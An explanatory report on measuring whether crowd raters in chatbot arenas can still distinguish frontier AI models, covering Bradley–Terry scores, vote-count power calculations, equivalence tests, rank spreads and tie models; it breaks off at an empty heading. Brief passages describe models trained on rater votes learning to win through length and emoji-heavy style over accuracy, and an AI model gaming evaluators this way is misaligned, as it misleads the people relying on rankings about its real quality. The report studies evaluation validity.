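# Detecting when non-expert raters can no longer tell frontier models apart

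## What a pairwise vote measures, and four reasons it can come out even

People often compare AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by reading two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. Each choice is a pairwise vote. Most voters are crowd raters, meaning that anyone may take part and nobody checks what they know about the subject of the prompt. Public websites called arenas collect millions of these votes and use them to rank models. This method is harder to trust for the strongest models than for models that differ in obvious ways, because the strongest models' answers can go beyond what an ordinary reader is able to check.

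Arena, the best known of these sites, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, run by the research group LMSYS. The text leaderboard it published on 22 November covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both have a score of 1,512, so we would expect each to win half the votes in a contest between them. An even split could mean that the models are equally good, but it could also have other causes. To see them, we have to look at how votes become scores and what raters do when they vote.

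### How an arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and receives answers from two models chosen by the site, shown side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, list as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. A vote for A or B is called a decisive vote. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast with the names already visible does not affect the rankings. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the site asks for a comparison rather than a mark out of ten because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. They expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, so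 the voters are not a sample of the general public.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site had been turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, and that since May the rankings have included the votes from these contests. These voters favoured the answer on the left, and Arena now corrects for that. It also discards the votes of users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

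At first the site used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, in which recent games count for more than old ones. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a move to the Bradley–Terry model, on the reasoning that most language models stay fixed after release and so the order of the votes should not matter. The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single number for its strength. A computer then searches for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable, with a tie entered as half a win and half a loss. If one model's score exceeds another's by D points, its predicted win rate is

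p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Only the gap matters. Adding 50 points to every model on the board would leave all the predictions as they were.

| Score gap D | Predicted win rate of the stronger model | Odds | Preference margin δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1.12 to 1 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 | 0.140 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 | 0.409 |

The last column gives the preference margin δ, which is the share of decisive (non-tied) votes that a model wins, minus one half. In *DSArena* (2026), an arena for AI agents that do data analysis, the leader was 133.1 points ahead of the runner-up, which means odds of about 2.15 to 1. The top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard are much closer, all within 26 points of each other, so the first should beat the tenth in only about 54% of votes.

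All of this assumes that one number per model is enough. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) argues that Arena votes violate this assumption in places. Equal scores are therefore weaker evidence than an even split of votes between the two models themselves, because the scores also draw on votes against hundreds of other opponents. The early data that Chiang and colleagues published include one such even split, between OpenAI's GPT-4-0613 and Mistral Medium, which met 566 times with a win rate of 0.50.

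### What happens inside a vote

A Bradley–Terry score summarizes many votes but doesn't describe how a rater decides each one. The standard account of that decision comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927) that a judgment between two things depends mainly on how far apart they are and how much the impression of each one varies. For example, the same essay can seem slightly better to the same person on one morning than on another.

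Applied to chatbots, the model works like this. Answer A has an average perceived quality q_A, and answer B has q_B. On any one reading, the rater's actual impression of each answer lands somewhere around its average, with a random spread σ. The rater picks whichever answer made the stronger impression. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of that spread:

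d′ = (q_A − q_B) / σ

If the two impressions vary independently and follow the bell curve, A wins with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because both impressions vary. With d′ = 0, each answer wins half the time. The better answer wins about 76% of the time with d′ = 1 and about 92% with d′ = 2. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve that gives nearly the same results, so a gap of 100 Arena points corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, and a gap of 20 points to about 0.1.

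In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, each better than the one before. Impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of B. The gap between B and C is also 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Yet judges prefer C to B exactly as often as they prefer B to A, in 71% of cases. The votes don't show that the second gap is larger because the noise grew in the same proportion.

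So a vote share depends on how large the difference in *perceived* quality is relative to the noise, and perceived quality need not match real quality. If one of two proofs has a subtle gap in its ninth step, a reader who cannot follow either proof past the fourth step may see them as equally good, so q_A equals q_B for that reader. A group of raters may have a judge ceiling, a level of answer quality above which they no longer perceive real differences. For pairs above the ceiling, d′ is zero however far apart the answers truly are. Noise alone is a milder problem, because enough votes will eventually reveal even a faint perceived difference, whereas more votes do not help if raters perceive none.

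Discriminative power is the general term for how well a group of raters separates better answers from worse ones, and d′ measures it. Reliability and validity are older terms from the theory of testing. Votes are reliable if different raters give the same verdict, or if one rater gives the same verdict twice. They are valid if they track the quality they are supposed to measure. Votes can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, but is wrong whenever the shorter answer is the correct one. Validity also depends on the purpose of the vote. A preference for a friendly tone is valid if the aim is to learn which answers people enjoy reading, but not if the aim is to learn which model is better at medicine.

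### Four explanations of an even split

The models may really be equal, at least on the prompts that people asked. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4-0613 with Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons about programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those about film recommendations. Raters who asked only about films would have found the two models nearly equal, and they would have been right about films. A 50–50 total can also hide differences that raters judged correctly, if one model is better at code and the other at prose.

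The result can also come out even because there are too few votes. If one model is rated 20 points above another, it should win 52.9% of the time, but over 100 votes its observed share will typically be off by about five percentage points, so an even split would not be surprising. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that detecting small margins takes hundreds of votes. The raters are doing their job in this case too, and the remedy is to collect more votes.

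The vote can also come out even when one model is better but the raters can't tell. The answers may be above their judge ceiling, or the difference may be somewhere they don't look, such as a wrong date in the middle of a fluent paragraph. Chiang and colleagues found that voters do overlook factual errors. Chen and colleagues point out that if voters became less able to tell answers apart, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes would drift towards one half. If voters couldn't tell the answers apart at all, the result would look the same as a vote between two identical models.

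Finally, raters may notice the differences between two models but reward the wrong ones. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) describes a hypothetical pair in which one model is accurate but terse, and the other is less accurate but writes long, flowery, nicely formatted answers. If voters value both accuracy and polish, the two advantages can cancel out and split the vote evenly, even though every voter noticed both.

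To estimate how much style counts, Li and colleagues added the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases between the two answers to the calculation that produces Arena's scores. This estimates the effects of these features separately, so a model's score should depend less on its formatting. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length mattered most. They acknowledge that the correction is rough, because length and quality can go together. An answer that includes step-by-step reasoning is longer, and may also be right more often.

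Only the last two explanations (imperceptible differences and misplaced rewards) are failures of the raters. The vote total alone can't show which of the four applies, and more than one may. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) had this problem. Its participants named an overall winner in 90% of comparisons, but on trust, ethics and safety they called 65% of comparisons a tie. The paper suggests that either the models have converged on safety or safety is hard to assess in a short conversation, and the tie rate is compatible with both.

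Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, observed that billions of dollars of investment were being judged by arena scores. Developers also use pairwise judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they chose. If raters cannot tell which answer is more accurate, their choices do not push the model towards accuracy. If they also favour longer answers, the model learns to write longer ones, and a leaderboard that relies on similar raters would then record the added length as progress.

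### The claim that voters cannot recognise a smarter model

The software engineer Sean Goedecke puts the pessimistic view most boldly in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, where he argues that past a certain point people are bad at judging the content of AI answers. Anyone could see that GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5, because GPT-3.5 got visibly confused. Comparing models at or above GPT-4's level is much harder. He likens this to conversation, where it is obvious when someone is less clever than you, but someone who says a thing you can't follow may be either cleverer than you or talking nonsense.

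Goedecke also argues that voters overrate style, and gives a good example. Meta entered a chat-tuned version of Llama 4 that wrote very long answers full of emojis, and it ranked second. The ordinary version that replaced it ranked 32nd. This is evidence that raters reward the wrong things, but not that they fail to notice the right ones, so the two claims need separate tests.

The main evidence for blindness is an anecdote. Goedecke asked two anonymous models about the policies of Lord Cornwallis in British-ruled India, received two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and could not say which was better. A historian might have been able to pick the better one, or might also have been unable to choose because the answers were equally good. Without an independent judgment of the two answers, the anecdote is consistent with both explanations.

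Arena's text leaderboard is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that voters can no longer separate models above the level of GPT-4. GPT-4's original release now ranks 307th, below a model with a score of 1,305, while Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527. The gap is at least 222 points, which gives the newer model a predicted win rate of at least 78%. Voters could be responding partly to tone and layout, but they have not lost the ability to separate these models. A narrower claim could still be true, that crowd raters can tell a 2026 model from a 2023 one but can't tell the best 2026 models from each other, at least on hard questions.

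In that form, the claim can be tested. If it is true, crowd raters should do little better than chance on pairs of strong answers where an independent check has already established which is better, and specialists should do well on the same pairs.

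## Checking first whether there are enough votes

Raters may be able to tell two models apart even when their votes are inconclusive. With 100 decisive votes, a standard significance test would miss a gap of 20 Arena points (a 52.9% win rate) about nine times in ten, even if raters noticed the difference and voted accordingly. So before asking whether raters can tell the models apart, we should work out how small a gap the test could reliably detect with the votes collected.

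### How many votes a small difference needs

Suppose the better model wins each of n decisive votes with probability ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin. When δ is small, the observed share of wins typically differs from the true share by about 1/(2√n), the standard error. For 2,500 votes, that is one percentage point.

The usual test declares a difference when the observed share lies more than z₁₋α/₂ standard errors from one half. Here α is the risk of a false alarm when the true split is even, and z with a subscript q is the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction q of the curve below it. For α = 5% the threshold is 1.96 standard errors. If the true margin were exactly that large, the observed share would fall short of the threshold half the time. To detect the difference with probability 1 − β, which statisticians call the power of the test, the true margin has to lie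 a further z₁₋β standard errors out. For 90% power that is another 1.28. So

δ = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / (2√n)

and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / (4δ²)

At 5% significance and 90% power this comes to 2.63/δ². Halving the margin quadruples the votes.

For a 20-point gap, δ is 0.0288 and n is about 3,200 decisive votes. If 35% of votes are ties, reaching that number takes about 4,900 votes in total.

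| Score gap | Preference margin δ | Decisive votes needed | Total votes if 35% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 51,000 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 12,700 | 19,500 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 3,200 | 4,900 |
| 50 | 0.071 | 510 | 790 |
| 100 | 0.140 | 130 | 210 |

Strictly, these figures apply to scores calculated without ties, which Arena also publishes. The main leaderboard counts a tie as half a win, which brings the scores closer together. A 20-point gap there means a larger margin among decisive votes, so if 35% of votes are ties, about 2,100 votes would be enough.

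The formula also gives the smallest margin a test will reliably detect with n decisive votes, which is 1.62/√n. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) applied this reasoning to human comparisons of machine translation systems, and found hints that most of them were too small to detect the differences being studied. The even split between GPT-4-0613 and Mistral Medium in the early Arena data has the same weakness. Even if all 566 of their votes were decisive, they could reliably reveal only a margin of at least 0.068, or about 48 Arena points, so the result rules out a large difference but not a moderate one.

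According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site lists a model once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. A thousand decisive votes are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 36 points, but today's ten leading models all lie within 26 points of each other. The votes are spread across many opponents, and the Bradley–Terry calculation pools them, so a model's score can be fairly precise even if it has rarely been compared with a particular rival. Confirming the seven-point gap between first and second place from direct comparisons alone would take roughly 20,000 votes between those two models, if about a quarter were ties. In one November copy of Arena's leaderboard, the leader had 4,273 votes against all opponents combined.

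### How often real comparisons are this close

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, independent researcher Wilson Lee looked at how often human evaluations run into this problem. Lee took votes from Chatbot Arena, dropped the ties, and kept the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. Most of these contests were lopsided, with a median margin of 0.32, which 26 votes would be enough to detect. But six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, and their median margin was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect. Each pair's margin after 50 votes was strongly correlated with its final margin (0.93), and pairs that looked nearly even early on still did after 200 votes.

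Lee concludes that an inconclusive evaluation often means too few votes rather than equal models. The arithmetic supports this, but the 17.6% is rough because it comes from only 34 pairs, and the true proportion could easily be anywhere from 8% to 34%. The models also date from around 2023, when chatbots differed more. All 45 pairs among Arena's current top ten have margins well below 0.10, so near-even contests are now normal at the frontier.

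Lee also compares Arena with MT-Bench, a benchmark with fixed questions and explicit grading criteria, and argues that MT-Bench's curated prompts make differences easier to detect. The evidence is mixed. In MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs were near even, a slightly higher proportion than in Arena, and the median margin of 0.29 was slightly lower. MT-Bench gave clearer results when Lee drew equal numbers of votes from each source, but that comparison seems to include many Arena pairs beyond the original 34, so it is not like for like.

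The proposed explanation is that results vary less from prompt to prompt in MT-Bench. For pairs of models that appear in both datasets, Lee finds that the variance between prompts is about 1.5 times higher in Arena. But nearly every Arena prompt has only one vote for a given pair, so a model's win rate on a prompt is either 0% or 100%. A single vote can't show whether the prompt truly favours one model or the voter just happened to choose it. The calculation attributes all of the variation to the prompts, which inflates the Arena figure. MT-Bench has several votes per question, so some of its variation is attributed to the voters instead.

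Lee's result for computer code needs similar caution, because it includes pairs with as few as ten decisive votes. In BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs before choosing, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) had margins of 0.10 or less. With only ten votes, a model that truly wins 70% of the time has about a one in three chance of winning four, five or six, which would put the pair in this near-even group by luck. The 41% may therefore not mean that code is especially hard to judge, even when voters can run it. For images, 14.2% of pairs had margins this small, again with a minimum of ten votes.

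### Why choosing prompts cleverly rarely helps

If votes are scarce, an evaluator can collect them where the models differ most. Suppose one model wins 66% of votes on coding prompts, which are a tenth of all prompts, and exactly half of the votes on everything else. Its overall margin is 0.016, which takes about 10,300 votes to detect. On coding prompts alone, the margin is 0.16, and about 100 votes would be enough. Sampling every topic first, then concentrating on those where the models seem to differ most, could save thousands of votes.

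Now suppose the model wins 51.6% of the time on every topic. The overall margin is the same, but no topic is more informative than another, so searching for a better one only uses up votes. Lee proves a general version of this. Near an even split, the information in a vote is roughly proportional to δ² for that kind of prompt. If many kinds of prompt each carry a little of the signal, moving votes between them hardly changes the total information, and no scheme can do much better in the worst case than giving each kind its ordinary share of votes.

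Lee then tried the two-stage approach on existing votes. On Arena data, with prompts grouped into broad types such as language, it gave no improvement on average and sometimes made detection less likely. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs. Even where the method works, its result is narrower than a finding about overall quality. In the example above, it would show that one model is better at coding, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that the model is better overall.

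Adding votes from a new source can also change what the scores measure, because the mix of tasks may shift. Arena reports that the ordinary chats it converts into contests tighten its confidence intervals, but that they also contain longer and harder prompts and more coding.

Lee recommends running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes, then using the formula to calculate how many the full study needs. In the paper's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the margin δ is 0.06 and the full study needs 731 votes. That number is unreliable, because the pilot result is compatible with any margin from about −0.08 to 0.20. It is safer to decide in advance what margin would matter and collect enough votes to detect it.

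### Showing that two models are practically equal

A significance test can fail to find a difference between two models, but it can't show that there isn't one. That requires an equivalence test. The evaluator first picks a margin too small to care about, say 0.02 in win rate in either direction, which is about 14 Arena points. The evaluator then assumes that the models differ by at least this much, and calls them equivalent only if the votes provide strong enough evidence against that assumption.

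The standard method uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that model A's margin is +0.02 or more, and the other that it is −0.02 or less. If both hypotheses can be rejected at the 5% level, the margin lies in between. A shortcut that always gives the same answer is to calculate a 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed share, and check that all of it falls between 48% and 52%.

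If the models are truly equal and the chosen limit is Δ, the test needs about 2.71/Δ² decisive votes to have a 90% chance of success, or about 6,800 votes for a limit of 0.02. To succeed, the observed share must differ from one half by no more than Δ minus 1.645 standard errors. This happens 90% of the time when that margin is itself 1.645 standard errors, so Δ has to equal 3.29 standard errors. With a limit of 0.02 and 6,800 votes, the test succeeds if the observed share is between 49% and 51%.

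These vote counts assume the best case. If the true margin is 0.01, which is still inside the limits, 6,800 votes will establish practical equality only about half the time, and reaching 90% power takes about 21,400 votes.

| Decisive votes | Model A's share | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equal within ±0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 51.0% | 46.9–55.1% | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 50.3% | 49.5–51.1% | No | Yes |
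| 10,000 | 51.0% | 50.2–51.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 54.0% | 53.2–54.8% | Yes | No |

Only the first row is inconclusive. In the third, the difference is real but too small to matter.

The evaluator should fix the limits before looking at the votes, because wide limits make it easy to call two models equivalent. With limits of ±0.10, about 270 votes would be enough to call two equal models equivalent, but the same limits allow a gap of 70 points, roughly the distance between first and 70th place on Arena's text leaderboard. Passing the test shows only that the votes are practically even. It rules out a shortage of votes as the explanation, but the models could still differ in ways that raters miss or that cancel out.

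### What Arena's rank spread means

Arena, then called LMArena, added a column called the rank spread to its leaderboard in November 2025 to show the uncertainty about each model's position. The spread is based on the confidence interval around each model's score. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, calculates these intervals, and its worked example uses the 95% level. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

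In the November copy with 4,273 votes for the leader, Arena gave that model a score of 1,526 ± 10, an interval of 1,516 to 1,536. No other model's interval lay entirely above the leader's, so its best rank was 1. The second and third models had intervals that reached 1,527 and 1,517, both above the leader's lower bound of 1,516, while the fourth model's interval stopped at 1,513. The leader's worst rank was therefore 3, and its spread was 1–3.

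Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can hide a difference that the votes have already established. The fourth model's spread was 3–10, which overlapped the leader's at rank 3, so the two counted as tied even though their confidence intervals didn't overlap. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 19-point gap between them is about 3.2 times its standard error, which would easily pass an ordinary significance test.

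The width of a spread depends on how many votes a model has and how many rivals have similar scores. A Google model in 21st place had 132,181 votes, a score of 1,487 ± 3 and a spread of 13–31. A Moonshot model in 24th place scored only two points less, but it had only 3,995 votes, an interval of ± 10 and a spread of 9–50. There is no reason to think that raters are worse at judging the Moonshot model's answers. The leader's interval was also ± 10, but its spread covered only three ranks because few models had similar scores. On a leaderboard that Arena calculates from fewer votes, the top model had 605 votes and an interval of ± 25. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so an interval of about that width is expected for a model with roughly a seventh of the Moonshot model's votes.

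If raters could not distinguish the top models, we would expect the intervals around the models' scores to shrink as votes came in, while the scores stayed close together. Even coin flips give a precise average if there are enough of them. The intervals and scores would behave the same way if the models were equally good.

### Repeat voters and other correlated votes

All of these calculations assume that votes are independent, but votes from the same person usually aren't. Someone who dislikes long answers tends to vote against the wordier model, so ten votes from that person are weaker evidence about raters in general than one vote each from ten people.

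If every rater casts m votes on a pair of models, and any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the number of votes needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten votes per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the number of decisive votes needed for a 20-point gap rises from 3,200 to about 6,000.

Correlation between votes is most harmful when it affects the whole group, for instance because all the voters come from one online community with its own tastes. Lee calculates that a margin of 0.05 requires 1,051 votes if they are independent, and 1,174 if there is a correlation of 0.0001 between all votes. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes from the same community is enough, because the error that voters share does not average out.

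Lee found practically no correlation between votes in the Arena data, but the check grouped votes by prompt, and over 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote, so there was almost nothing to correlate. The check did not test whether votes by the same person are correlated.

Arena limits some kinds of repetition. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter that caps the number of votes kept for the most common prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. Its explanation of its confidence intervals, published the same month, describes giving less weight to frequently played matchups but mentions no grouping of votes by person. If a few heavy users have strong and consistent tastes, the published intervals are too narrow. In Arena's video contests, several people could at first vote on the same two clips, so a glitch in one clip could affect many votes. Since March 2026, only the person who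 wrote the prompt can vote.

An evaluator who knows which rater cast each vote can correct for this by resampling. The evaluator draws raters at random, with replacement, keeps all the votes of each rater drawn, and recalculates the margin. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the margin depends on who took part. The effect can be large in studies with a small paid panel. If 40 raters cast 80 decisive votes each, with a correlation of 0.05, their 3,200 votes carry only about as much information as 650 independent ones. That is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 45 points, but not one of 20.

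## What the tie rate shows and what it hides

Most of the calculations so far have excluded ties, but ties are a large part of the data. Of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% were ties, and in another 17.0% the voter called both answers bad. People differ in how readily they press the tie button, and the tie rate depends far more on that habit than on what differences they can see. A rising tie rate therefore doesn't by itself show that raters can no longer tell the models apart.

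### Adding a threshold to Thurstone's model

In Thurstone's model, the rater picks whichever answer made the stronger impression, and the perceived difference between the two follows the bell curve N(d′, 2), which has an average of d′ and a variance of 2. This leaves no room for ties, since two impressions are almost never exactly equal. The usual remedy is a tie threshold, τ, which is how large the difference must seem before the rater names a winner. According to the short history in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Glenn and David added such a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960. The rater votes for A if the perceived difference is above τ, votes for B if it is below −τ, and otherwise presses "tie":

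P(A) = Φ((d′ − τ) / √2)

P(B) = Φ((−d′ − τ) / √2)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

Suppose a group of raters starts with d′ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5. The table shows what happens if they lose all sensitivity, or if they keep the same sensitivity but become more hesitant to name a winner.

| Raters | d′ | τ | Vote for A | Tie | Vote for B | A's share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 26% | 24% | 68% |
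| After losing all sensitivity | 0 | 0.5 | 36% | 28% | 36% | 50% |
| After becoming more hesitant | 0.5 | 1 | 36% | 49% | 14% | 71% |

The tie rate rises by less than two percentage points when raters completely lose the ability to tell the models apart, but it nearly doubles when they merely become more hesitant to pick a winner. Someone who monitored only the tie rate would therefore miss the lost ability and raise a false alarm about the hesitancy.

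Noise alone often makes two equal answers seem different, so when d′ falls to zero, many of the votes that used to go to A go to B instead of becoming ties. The tie rate is highest when d′ is zero and falls slowly as d′ grows. With τ = 0.5, it is still 22% when d′ = 1 and 11% when d′ = 2.

When two models are as close as today's leaders, the gap between them barely changes the tie rate. A gap of 20 Arena points is a d′ of about 0.1, which lowers the tie rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point compared with two equal models. Detecting that drop reliably would take nearly ten million votes on each pair. Counting how often each model wins the decisive votes would reveal the same gap after about 2,700 votes in total, including ties.

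### Estimating sensitivity and the threshold separately

Fortunately, three vote shares are enough to estimate both numbers. Food scientists have long used the same kind of ballot, in which tasters compare two samples and may answer "no difference". They call it the 2-AC protocol, for "two-alternative choice", and Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, explain how to calculate d′ and τ with their margins of error. Let b be the share of votes for B and t the share of ties. The function Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a share into a position on the bell curve. Then

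z₁ = Φ⁻¹(b) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(b + t)

τ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

d′ = −(z₁ + z₂) / √2

For the hesitant raters in the table, b is 0.144 and t is 0.494, so z₁ is −1.06 and z₂ is 0.35. The formulas give τ = 1 and d′ = 0.5, which shows that only the threshold has changed.

Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff's *R-companion* (2023) to that paper has an example with ten votes: two for one product, six for the other and two for "no difference". The estimates are τ = 0.42 and d′ = 0.77, but the 95% interval for d′ runs from −0.27 to 1.86, so ten votes can't establish a preference.

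The companion also shows how to compare two groups, using a hypothetical example of 100 women whose votes split 20, 20 and 60, and 100 men whose votes split 10, 20 and 70. A test of whether both groups share one threshold gives a p-value of 0.38, so there is no good evidence that they differ in how readily they name a winner. With a common τ of 0.47, the estimate of d′ is 0.79 for women and 1.24 for men, a difference that falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. An evaluator could use the same test to compare crowd raters with specialists, or votes from two months.

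One pair's votes can never show that the model is wrong. The three shares always add up to 100%, so only two of them are independent, and the model has two unknowns. It can therefore perfectly fit any result in which raters used both buttons.

The formulas can give the wrong answer when raters have opposite tastes. Suppose half of them see A as better with d′ = 2, the other half see B as better by the same amount, and everyone has τ = 0.5. The votes split evenly and only 11% are ties. The formulas would then give d′ = 0 and τ = 0.19, as if the raters saw no difference but rarely called a tie. These raters actually see a large difference and disagree about which model is better. Real tastes do vary this much. In a yoghurt test that the companion analyses, the average d′ under one condition was about 0.9 in favour of one yoghurt, but the standard deviation between tasters was 1.65. On those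 figures, more than a quarter of tasters would lean towards the other yoghurt.

### Using identical pairs as a baseline

A low tie rate with an even split could therefore mean strong disagreement or a low threshold for stating a preference. To tell which, the evaluator needs to know how often these raters declare a tie when there is no difference. Food scientists measure this by serving two identical samples, known as a placebo pair. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call it well established that a sizeable share of people state a preference between identical samples even when they can answer "no preference". The share can depend on the type of product, and they discuss a proposal to record the expected share for each type as an "identicality norm". Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for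 the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, build a model for tests that include both placebo and ordinary pairs, so that evaluators can use the placebo votes to correct for response habits.

If d′ is zero and the tie rate is t₀, the threshold is

τ = √2 × Φ⁻¹((1 + t₀) / 2)

A tie rate of 28% on placebo pairs would give a threshold of about 0.5. If the same raters called ties on only 11% of votes between two real models, and the other votes split evenly, it would be more likely that the raters disagreed about which model was better than that they couldn't tell the models apart.

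This method needs a small change for chatbot answers. Unlike tasters given two cups of the same drink, readers can see at once that two texts are identical. A better placebo is a pair of answers that one model wrote separately to the same prompt. These answers will often share a style, though, so raters may call ties more often than they would for equally good answers from two different models.

### The tie models behind rankings

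Researchers who rank many models at once usually use Bradley–Terry strengths instead of d′. Each model has a strength π, and π_A/π_B is the odds that A beats B when ties are impossible. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model handle ties.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, applies the threshold idea to the Bradley–Terry curve. It has one extra number, θ, which is at least 1 and grows as raters become more hesitant:

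P(A) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_B)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)π_Aπ_B / ((π_A + θπ_B)(θπ_A + π_B))

With θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula for P(A) is the ordinary Bradley–Terry one.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different assumption, that the option of a tie should not affect the odds between A and B. Its extra number is ν, which is zero if there are no ties:

P(A) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

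P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

Dividing P(A) by P(B) gives π_A/π_B whatever ν is, so if only two models are compared, ties between them don't affect the estimated ratio of their strengths. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) discusses an objection to this that H. A. David had raised. If A beats B 48 times and loses 24 times, with no draws, the strength ratio is 2. If A instead wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32, the score is still 48 to 24 when a draw counts as half a win. But Davidson's model now gives a ratio of 4, so A looks twice as strong relative to B because the two drew more often.

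The choice of model matters a good deal here:

| How ties enter the calculation | 48 wins, 24 losses, no ties | 32 wins, 8 losses, 32 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each (Bradley–Terry) | 2.0 (120 Arena points) | 2.0 (120 points) |
| Threshold (Rao–Kupper) | 2.0 (120 points) | 2.5 (161 points) |
| No effect on the odds (Davidson) | 2.0 (120 points) | 4.0 (241 points) |

Edwards was studying chess, where the players themselves produce the draws, and many draws suggest that they are close in strength. The proposed fix is to estimate strengths first, in a way that agrees with counting draws as half-wins, and only then estimate how prone the players are to draw. The case for this is weaker with votes. Thirty-two ties might mean that the answers were close, but they might also mean that the raters were hesitant, and when hesitant raters do name a winner, they have usually seen a difference.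 The threshold model allows for this, which is why it gives a ratio above 2, though well below 4. However, Davidson pointed out that even when every pair has met equally often, the threshold model can rank a competitor above another that scored more points, which Davidson's model never does in that case.

An experiment could show which assumption fits chatbot votes better. The evaluator would remove the tie button for a random half of raters. Davidson's model predicts that this would leave A's share of decisive votes unchanged. Under the threshold model, the share would move towards one half, because raters would have to vote on differences they barely noticed. For the raters at the start of the earlier example, it would fall from 68% to 64%.

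Both models assume one tie setting for every pair of models, and Arena's data contradict this. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both models to 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots, 20.4% of them ties. With a single tie parameter, both predicted wins and losses reasonably well but were poor at predicting ties. The obvious solution is to give each pair its own parameter, but there were 3,455 pairs, and with that many free numbers the model would start to fit the noise. Instead, they wrote θ as e^η and built the value of η for models i and j from numbers attached to each of the two:

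η_ij = g_i·φ_j + g_j·φ_i

Here φ_i is a list of numbers fixed in advance for model i, and g_i is a list of the same length estimated from the votes. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Longer lists let the tie rate vary more freely between pairs.

Replacing the Rao–Kupper version's single parameter with lists of ten numbers cut its typical error in the number of ties per pair from 103.5 to 23.1. On the tenth of the data held back for testing, the error fell from 67.4 to 32.1. Lists of 20 numbers fitted the original data even better, but the error on the held-back data rose to 66.4, almost as high as with a single parameter.

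A higher tie rate for one pair of models than for another is weak evidence that raters find the first pair harder to separate, because the models in that pair may write more similar answers. The treatment of ties matters less for ranking. Ameli and colleagues found that the top positions were stable across all the methods they compared, and that the treatment of ties affected the order less than whether the method allowed models' performances to be correlated.

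### Do close models tie more often?

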